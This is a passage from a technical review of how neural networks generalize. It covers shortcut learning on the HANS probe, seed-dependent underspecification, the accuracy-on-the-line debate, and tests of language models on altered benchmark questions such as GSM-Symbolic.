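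Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, got round this with a genetic algorithm. They started with 125,000 random networks and, over 25,000 generations, randomly changed their connections and weights and kept the ones with better MDL scores. On aⁿbⁿ, the resulting network scored 100%, compared with 99.8% for the best conventionally trained one. That difference is small, but the evolved networks were simple enough for the researchers to work out exactly how they operate and to prove that the aⁿbⁿ network is correct for every n.

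The method also learned to add binary numbers from 100 examples, scoring 100% while the best conventional network scored 74.9%. It did worse on strings with equal numbers of a's, b's, c's and d's, scoring 68.6% after training on 100 examples, compared with 99.8% for the best conventional network. With 500 examples, its score rose to 99.9%.

### When the shortest description is a shortcut

The rule with the shortest description can change with the data. Ahuja and colleagues showed this by comparing hand-written grammars for a simple subject-verb agreement task. They scored each grammar on a combination of its simplicity and its fit to the data, a measure closely related to minimum description length (MDL). Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

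For data with 120 sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar scored higher (−1,006) than the linear one (−1,235). The linear grammar fitted the data slightly better, but it needed 63 rewriting rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical one. For data with only 12 patterns, both scored lower than a crude grammar that lets any type of word follow any other. Transformers trained on the first data set learned the hierarchical rule, while those trained on the second showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules. This is a correlation across only two data sets, but it agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that models need varied sentences before they settle on a general rule.

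*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same point to object to relying on simplicity. Suppose a learner must recognise aⁿbⁿ after training on all strings of up to four letters. Of these, only "ab" and "aabb" belong to the language. The rule "accept only these two strings" fits all the data and can be shorter than a rule that counts. A learner that picks the shortest rule may therefore pick this one and reject every longer string in the language.

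More data would solve this problem, because the list grows with every new length while the counting rule stays the same. Other shortcuts, such as copying a number that always matches the answer in training, don't get longer as examples are added. Yang and colleagues trained transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by writing out each step. In one experiment, they arranged the training data so that an intermediate result always equalled the final answer. The network scored 100% on the ordinary test. When the intermediate result no longer matched the answer, its accuracy fell to 7%, and it gave the intermediate result as its answer 92.7% of the time.

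A second network had access only to the part of the problem it was currently solving, which excluded the misleading number, and it scored 87.3%. The experiment used ordinary transformers, not a search for the shortest rule, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't test MDL directly.

The mathematical case for simplicity doesn't remove this danger. Yang and colleagues restate a standard theorem: if a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits n random examples, and that rule takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

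expected error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples, the expected error is below 0.7% with 95% confidence. Like the guarantee for held-out tests, this bound covers only the training distribution. A 1,000-bit shortcut that fits the examples therefore gets the same bound as an intended rule of that length, and a shorter shortcut gets a tighter one.

### Networks trained on what children hear

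The question-formation experiments described so far used small artificial languages. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million words of transcribed adult speech to children. American children have heard roughly 10 to 33 million words by age three.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained networks to predict the next word. For statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", they then compared the probabilities that the networks gave to six possible questions. The networks most often gave the highest probability to "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which has the first auxiliary at the front but leaves out the main clause's auxiliary. Only one of the six questions ranked highest less often than the correct one, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?"

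In the second experiment, the networks trained on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from the transcripts. They almost always got the first word right on held-out pairs. On new sentences where the two rules give different answers, their first words matched the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Some networks had first learned to predict words across the whole collection of transcripts, which made the LSTMs slightly more likely to follow the hierarchical rule and the transformers slightly less likely.

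Neither rule fully describes what the networks learned. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually put the same auxiliary first, wherever it stood in the statement. If a test had offered only the linear and hierarchical answers, this pattern could have looked like a mixture of the two rules.

The 2018 experiment showed that a network without a built-in hierarchical constraint can learn to choose the main clause's auxiliary from ambiguous examples, at least in a toy language. That counts against Chomsky's argument that a learner must have such a constraint to make this choice. As McCoy and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that children lack one. They also note that the result is compatible with a weaker claim, that a learner needs only a bias towards hierarchical rules and not an absolute constraint.

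The experiment with child-directed speech shows that a network can fit the statistics of that speech well without learning the hierarchical rule. Yedetore and colleagues suggest that other general-purpose learners might still learn the rule, or that only learners with a hierarchical bias can. They lean towards the second possibility because LSTMs and transformers were the best general-purpose learners of language available. That inference seems weak, because two architectures trained in a few ways can't represent all general-purpose learners. In the other experiments, the same kind of transformer learned different rules depending on its objective, its training time and the sentences it copied.

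The networks also learned only from text. Children hear intonation and rhythm, see what people are talking about, have some idea of what a speaker means, and get responses when they speak. Any of these might help them work out how words group together. The networks' task was easier in one respect, though, because their text was already divided into words, while children have to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

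## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of a probe

In the grammar experiments, networks with almost the same score on ordinary questions followed different rules, sometimes only because their random seeds differed. But those networks learned tiny languages that researchers had made ambiguous on purpose, and models that learn from everyday text and photographs may not behave the same way. If models with higher benchmark scores also did reliably better on targeted probes, developers could pick the model with the highest score. Some experiments have found almost no relationship between benchmark and probe scores, while one with more than 3,000 models found a nearly perfect one.

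### Building a probe for sentence pairs

In *natural language inference*, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A standard benchmark for the task is MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs.

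McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models could do well on MNLI without working out who did what to whom. They named three shortcuts:

- *Lexical overlap*: answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.
- *Subsequence*: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
- *Constituent*: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

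They expected models to learn these shortcuts because the shortcuts usually give the right answer on MNLI's training set. In that set, 2,158 pairs have full lexical overlap and are entailments, while 261 have full overlap and are not. A model that followed the lexical overlap shortcut would be right on 89% of the pairs it applies to. The figure is about 95% for each of the other two shortcuts. The 261 exceptions are also weak evidence against the lexical overlap shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation.

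The team then built a probe called HANS. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Here is one pair of each kind, with the premise before the arrow and the hypothesis after it:

| Shortcut | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
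| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The probe was designed to rule out some other explanations for a model's answers. Every sentence had to be plausible, since a model could reject "The book read the student" just because it is absurd. Templates that depended on a verb's grammar used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction needed, so that a model couldn't fail merely because a verb was unfamiliar.

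"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI: one that ignores word order, one that reads words in sequence, one that receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT. All four did well on MNLI. On HANS, they were almost always right when the shortcuts gave the correct answer, but they mostly scored below 10% when the shortcuts gave the wrong one, although guessing would score 50%.

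The comparison between the two halves matters more than either score. A model that found the sentences baffling and guessed would score about 50% on both. A model that answered "non-entailment" every time would score 0% on the first half and 100% on the second. The shortcuts predict the pattern that McCoy and colleagues found, close to 100% and then close to 0%. (So does a habit of answering "entailment" to any simple sentence about lawyers and actors. Every pair in HANS has full lexical overlap, so HANS alone can't rule this out.)

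No single shortcut exactly describes BERT's behaviour. It correctly labelled the second sentence as not implied by the first in 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but in none of the pairs that swap subject and object. For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly classified "The doctor resigned" as not implied about half the time. It never did so for "The lawyer danced", which isn't implied either.

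### One hundred runs of BERT

That BERT was a single trained model. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. Every copy started from the same version of BERT, which had already learned from a large body of text. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

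On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All of them were right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526. On average, two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

The models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, and from 5% to 55% on all the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer.

The high agreement on MNLI is consistent with this because subject-object swaps are too rare in MNLI to affect agreement much, whereas that part of HANS consists entirely of them.

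The seed mostly affected how much a model relied on the lexical overlap shortcut. Results in the other five categories of HANS were fairly consistent across runs. Even on lexical overlap, the best runs did only modestly better than chance on most kinds of sentence, so none of the 100 models had learned the intended rule.

McCoy and colleagues think the likely reason is that many different sets of weights fit MNLI about equally well, and BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one of them consistently. Nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous, so the seed effects found with synthetic grammar also occur with ordinary text. Because of these effects, a probe result from one run is a poor guide to how an architecture generalizes. The BERT that got every subject-object swap wrong in the original HANS experiment could have got two-thirds of them right with another seed.

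### Raising the probe score without raising the benchmark score

Researchers can also change a model's probe score on purpose. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes an automated way to find shortcuts and train models not to use them.

The system first prompts a language model to examine MNLI and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a sentence pair has the pattern. Statistical tests then identify the patterns that tend to occur with a particular answer. Next, a language model rewrites some pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and the system measures how the trained model's prediction changes.

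Reducing the overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the model's probability for "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points. This is evidence that overlap itself, and not just the simplicity of the sentences, produced the HANS results. The evidence is imperfect because an edit that removes one pattern can also change other things about a sentence.

A model does not necessarily use a pattern in the data as a shortcut. Of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava selected, the one with the strongest statistical link to its answer (contradiction) was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. They found no reliable sign that BERT or RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained on more text, used this pattern. But they had only 27 usable examples, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

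To discourage the shortcuts, the main model was trained together with a small one that receives as input only which patterns are present. The main model then gains less by learning what the small one can already predict. The version that did best on HANS also gave extra weight to rare combinations, such as high overlap without entailment. The table shows accuracy on HANS, averaged over three seeds. The last three columns cover the pairs on which each shortcut is wrong.

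| Model and training | HANS overall | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 52.4% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| BERT, shortcuts discouraged | 65.0% | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa, standard | 74.5% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| RoBERTa, shortcuts discouraged | 78.6% | 90.2% | 39.8% | 55.2% |

The new training changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI by less than 1.2 points, but raised its accuracy on the hard lexical-overlap pairs by 46 points. A developer looking only at MNLI would hardly have noticed the difference. BERT still got more than 97% of the entailment pairs right, so it hadn't simply become more likely to answer "non-entailment". The size of the gain is uncertain, because the new accuracy of 55.5% on the hard pairs has a standard deviation of 18.5 points across only three seeds.

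Standard BERT scored about 99% on one half of HANS and 5% on the other. These average to an overall score of 52.4%, which could easily be mistaken for the result of guessing.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. This is a problem when those models behave differently in use, as they often do.

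One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of β people a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D.

Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For example, a β of 0.3 and a D of 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, as do a β of 0.7 and a D of 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by the usual method, its forecast depended on their starting value of D.

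They distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. In one set of skin photographs, surgeons had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, so every well-trained model should have the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a model without the fault would score just as well, but training may not find it. Retraining with different seeds helps tell the two apart, since models with a structural fault should all fail in much the same way.

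D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, 50 times on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday images, changing only the random seed. The models averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation was hard for all of the models, but the much larger spread shows that reaching similar accuracy on ImageNet did not determine how well a model handled it.

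A model's ImageNet score did not help predict its score on the corrupted images. The 50 models' ImageNet scores differed only about as much as they would by chance if all the models were equally good, so the differences contained little information for predicting anything.

In the medical example, the team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting weights of the final training stage. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. The models' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test. A smaller test gives noisier scores, and there were only 287 of these photographs, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).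 Two of the models gave nearly identical risk estimates for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera.

The same team's results for skin conditions are weaker. Ten models differed more in their accuracy on particular skin types than in their overall accuracy. The variation on one type was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), but the team tested four types, and sampling noise could easily explain the variation on the other three. The team calls these results exploratory.

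### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence that benchmark accuracy can predict performance on other tests, which it appears to do poorly in the evidence discussed so far. In *Accuracy on the Line*, they trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on its own training distribution and on a shifted one, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of tests, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

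The table shows R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the straight line accounts for. (Before fitting the lines, they stretched both scales so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than a step from 50% to 51%.)

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images in ten categories | New images, collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
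| CIFAR-10 | Images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | New images, collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The models varied widely, from modern neural networks to older methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early, or giving it as little as 1% of the data moved it along the same line.

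The models usually did worse on the shifted test, and the line shows by how much. So a team that has already measured a range of models on the shifted test can predict how a new one will do. Without labelled examples from the new setting, however, the team can't tell where the line is. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the pattern helps in choosing between models but doesn't by itself give a model's accuracy after the shift.

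### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which the line appears. It also suggests why a targeted probe might break it.

1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its correct answer y is +1 or −1. The inputs are normally distributed around yμ, where μ is a fixed list of numbers, with standard deviation σ in every direction.
2. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) and Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m.
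3. In the shifted distribution, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ. Here Δ is a random direction of length 1, and α, β and γ are fixed numbers.
4. Substituting these into the formula for m gives a shifted accuracy of Φ((α/γ)m + (β/γσ)·c), where c is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so c is close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√d. That leaves only the first term, and every linear classifier falls on a line with slope α/γ.

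Suppose d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, and γ and σ are both 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the original distribution gets about 87.5% on the shifted one. A random direction for Δ changes the quantity inside Φ by only about 0.0016. But if someone picks a Δ of the same size that points directly against the classifier's weights, c is −1 and the accuracy falls to about 74%.

Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data can disappear when an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the models. HANS's designers chose its sentences based on a guess about what models would learn, so the shift was neither adversarial in that sense nor random.

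Accuracy on familiar data also failed to predict accuracy under some shifts that weren't designed to make models fail. The clearest case is a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, used to test tumour detection. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differ mostly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. The variation remained wide when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten runs, so random seeds alone don't explain it.

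Another exception is random noise added to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, as the mathematical model predicts.

### Tests that leave the shortcut in place

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, accept that the lines exist but dispute what they show. Researchers had used these shifted tests to find out whether models depend on *spurious correlations*, meaning cues that go with the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. Ordinary training often did as well on these tests as methods designed to avoid such cues. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that most of the tests don't change the cues enough to reveal whether a model depends on them, so these results don't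 establish that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

Stanford HAI's account of this research, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives a medical example. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model can score well by looking for the tube. Suppose a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment. The model will do well there too, so comparing its accuracy at the two hospitals will not reveal that it misses patients who still need a diagnosis and so have no tube.

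An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if the shift reverses the misleading correlation or weakens it enough. When it does, accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data no longer have a strong positive correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore treat a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies as a warning that a test is unsuitable for this purpose. They found such a correlation in most of the leading tests they examined.

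The warning about tests with a line seems right, but a test without one may still not reveal whether models use shortcuts. Independent pixel noise weakened the line on CIFAR-10, for example, which can happen without any shortcut. Stanford HAI reports the team's advice that researchers should prefer tests without a line, but they still have to check that the test changes a cue the models might be using. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural events that do this, such as a pandemic.

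A strong linear relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on shifted examples can also hide failures on part of a test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method to find groups of shifted examples where this relationship does not hold. The groups are coherent in meaning, which makes it less likely that the search found them by chance. Average accuracy over the whole test can rise steadily while accuracy on one recognisable kind of example does not.

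### A shortcut that does no harm

Calling a test "misspecified" may be too strong if it resembles how people will use the model. If the misleading cue is as reliable in use as it was in training, a model that relies on it will do fine. Li (2026) works this out for a case simple enough to solve exactly in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*.

The correct answer Y and the two cues the learner receives are each +1 or −1. The stable cue Z has correlation γ with Y in both training and the test. The shortcut cue S has correlation ρ_train with Y in training and ρ_test in the test. A cue with correlation ρ matches Y with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The learner is a standard linear classifier that gives each cue a weight, with a penalty on large weights.

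Li separates three things that people often confuse. First, the learner gives S some positive weight whenever ρ_train is above zero. This alone needn't cause mistakes, because if Z is always right, the learner gives it more weight than S and always follows Z. Second, if ρ_train is greater than γ, the learner gives S more weight than Z and follows S whenever they disagree. Third, following S lowers accuracy only if ρ_test is below γ, and the loss compared with following Z is (γ − ρ_test)/2.

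In Li's worked example, γ is 0.55 and ρ_train is 0.80. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Rule | Training distribution | Test with ρ_test = 0.70 | Test with ρ_test = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stable cue | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Follow the shortcut cue | 90% | 85% | 35% |

Training produces the second rule, the shortcut. The same trained model does better than the stable rule on the first shifted test and worse than guessing on the second. We can't tell whether the shortcut is dangerous without knowing what will happen to the cue.

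The same table has an example for each side of the dispute about the line, which plots shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy. On the first shifted test, the rule with the higher ordinary score also has the higher shifted score, so the line through the two rules rises. On the second, that rule has the lower shifted score, so the line falls. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated.

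Li's example is a structural failure, because the shortcut really is the more accurate rule in training. Now raise γ to 0.80. Both rules score 90% on the ordinary test, which can no longer separate them, but on the reversed test one scores 90% and the other 35%. That is underspecification, in about the smallest form it can take. (Real models have far more than two cues, and Li doesn't offer the example as a general account of shortcut learning.)

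### When the ordinary score is a good guide

Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a probe result depends partly on which models are being compared. The MNLI scores of the 100 BERTs fell within 1.2 points of each other, while Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from crude to excellent. D'Amour and colleagues have data on both kinds of comparison. Besides ResNet-50, they tested BiT, a larger network first trained on a separate collection of 300 million images. BiT scored 10 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 36 points higher on pixelated images. ImageNet accuracy therefore predicted which of the two networks would do better on pixelated images, but it didn't help in choosing between runs of the same network.

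It also matters why one model scores higher than another. In Li's example, reading the stable cue more accurately improves a model's score on every test, while switching to the shortcut improves it only where the shortcut still works. Crude and excellent models probably differ mostly in how accurately they read the stable cue, which would help explain why the lines are so straight. Two runs of the same model may differ mainly in how much they rely on each cue, and then the ordinary score is little help in predicting the probe result.

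The last condition is that the shifted test must leave the important cues roughly as they were, or contain few examples on which they mislead. New photographs collected in much the same way as the old ones meet this condition. The half of HANS on which the shortcuts fail severely violates it, because 89% of the examples with full lexical overlap in MNLI's training set are labelled entailment, and none in that half are.

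Even a clearly better model can be worse on a particular probe. RoBERTa beat BERT by 22 points on HANS after standard training. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained both models to detect toxic comments, and measured their accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. RoBERTa's extra pretraining had made it less dependent on word overlap but had not stopped it from associating certain identities with toxicity.

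A developer can therefore reasonably use the benchmark to discard weak models. To choose among the strong ones, the developer needs more than one training run of each and test examples in which the suspect cue changes. For the retinal models, those examples would be photographs from the camera the clinic will use.

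## Large language models on altered benchmark questions

In the experiments on SCAN, logic puzzles and MNLI, researchers knew which examples their models had trained on. Outsiders rarely know this about a leading large language model, because the training text runs to trillions of words and most developers don't publish it. Researchers therefore alter existing benchmark questions and compare a model's scores on the original and altered versions. Some large models have scored more than 30 points lower on the altered versions, but a drop alone doesn't show that a model was using a shortcut.

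### What changes when the training data are unknown

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. The model can recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score no longer estimates its accuracy on new questions. The risk is greatest for popular benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions, has been public since 2021, so a model trained on web text collected since then may have seen any of its 1,319 test questions.

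Undisclosed training data also make it hard to say which questions are out-of-distribution. A school problem with a new name and new numbers may be new to every model, but the training data probably contain thousands of problems that need the same steps. Whether the altered problem is in-distribution depends on how similar two problems must be to count as the same kind, and outsiders can't measure how often each kind appears in the data.

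Altering a question partly avoids this difficulty, because researchers can then test for a suspected shortcut without knowing whether the model has seen the original. They do need to know how the change should affect the correct answer and how it would affect the answer the shortcut produces.

### One problem, five alterations

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis.

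| Alteration | New version | Correct answer | Answer a shortcut might give |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Maya picks 31 plums, then 46, then twice the first number | 139 | 190, from memory |
| Irrelevant addition | Five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small | 190 | 185, by subtracting the five |
| Placeholder nouns | X1 picks 44 X2, and so on | 190 | A guess |
| Removed input | Friday's number is missing | None can be calculated | Any definite number |
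| Reversed relation | On Sunday he picks half of Friday's number | 124 | 190, from the familiar pattern |

An answer of 185 is better evidence of a shortcut than an answer of 47, because a particular shortcut would produce 185. A lower score alone shows only that the new version caused more errors, perhaps because its numbers are harder to add, its wording is unclear, or it lacks something a competent solver would use.

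### New numbers and small kiwis

The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical new version. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers.

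Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. A model that had memorised the steps of a solution could cope with a new name but not with new numbers. A model that understood the problem but was bad at arithmetic could show the same pattern.

The researchers then added irrelevant clauses to the problems, such as the one about small kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both wrongly answered 185 to the kiwi problem. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, didn't generally restore accuracy. The researchers hypothesized that the models of the time were copying solution steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

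Some of the evidence in GSM-Symbolic is weaker than it looks. The paper highlights how much scores varied across its 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18. A spread of 12 or 15 points therefore adds little to what the average score already shows.

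The drop in the average needs the same scrutiny. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem don't count as 50 independent problems. Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect is probably real for some models. The other 12 may also have changed, since a test with only 100 original questions for comparison can miss a real difference.

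Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in their range. They measured the load on a solver's arithmetic by

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For the kiwi problem, γ is log₁₀ 44 + log₁₀ 58, or about 3.4. Changing the numbers to 440 and 580 would raise it to 5.4 without changing the reasoning. Once the researchers allowed for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight affected models.

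The remaining failures have more than one cause. Microsoft's phi-2 did worse on the altered questions when it did the arithmetic itself, but not when it wrote a short program to do it. This suggests that its arithmetic was poor but its grasp of the problems was mostly sound. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation the researchers found was reliance on learned patterns. All 20 models have under 30 billion adjustable weights, and none is recent.

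In later tests, changing the names and numbers in questions lowered accuracy slightly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports results for three models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B. Their average accuracy was 1.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K when they wrote out their reasoning, and 4.3 points lower when they had to answer directly.

For irrelevant additions, the most informative recent test is by Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Starting from the same 100 problems, Golsefid had a language model write thousands of altered versions, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them. Here are the results from August 2026 for four models:

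| Model | Original problems | Irrelevant sentences added | Long background added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 94.3% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 89.3% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| phi4-mini (Microsoft) | 72.3% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

(The last two columns give more weight to problems whose text changed more.)

The additions barely lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, while GPT-4o-mini lost over 20 points. Models that did better on the original problems did not always lose less, since phi4-mini, the weakest of the four on those problems, lost nothing.

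Golsefid also made problems unanswerable. When essential information was missing, all four models objected 92% to 95% of the time. Other problems had impossible premises, such as a version of the kiwi problem in which Oliver gives away more kiwis than he has. The three models from OpenAI and Google objected to only 7% or 8% of these and otherwise did the arithmetic, while phi4-mini objected to 47%. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but it didn't prevent them when information was missing. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, graded the responses, and Golsefid recommends checking its grades against people's.

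People might fail some of these questions too. In ordinary conversation, a speaker who mentions that five kiwis were small usually has a reason, so a reader could suppose Oliver threw them away. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) describes GSM-Symbolic problems on which a model failed in the same way with three methods, and suggests giving these problems to people to find out whether they are ambiguous.

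### Replacing the nouns

People can answer a question about smoking and cancer from general knowledge, without using the figures it supplies. In *Caliper* (June 2026), Yu and Zhou replaced meaningful nouns with placeholders, so that "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, to find out how much language models depend on general knowledge.

The study used three benchmarks about cause and effect. Each CLadder item contains probabilities and a yes-or-no question about them. CRASS questions are about what would have happened in an everyday situation if something had been different, and e-CARE tests common-sense knowledge of causes and effects. The table shows averages for nine large models, including Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. The CLadder row covers only questions about the effect of an intervention.

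| Benchmark | Original nouns | Placeholders | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.0 |
| CLadder | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |

Noise can't explain the CRASS result, in which all nine models lost at least 22 points. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning without the familiar words.

The largest losses are the hardest to interpret. When placeholders replace the nouns, a question about what would have happened if a man had dropped a pillow instead of a glass becomes one about X1 dropping X2 instead of X3, which nobody could answer. On CRASS and e-CARE, knowledge of everyday objects is part of the intended rule, so removing the nouns removes information that a competent solver needs. CLadder is a fairer test because the probabilities stay in the question, and the average loss there is 6.7 points.

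Even on CLadder, the replacement damages some questions. One gives the probability that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee (66%) and for people who don't (42%), and asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. The program replaced "drinking" with "X2" but left "drink" unchanged, so the new version asks about "X2 coffee" without defining X2. Qwen2.5-14B got the original right and the altered one wrong.

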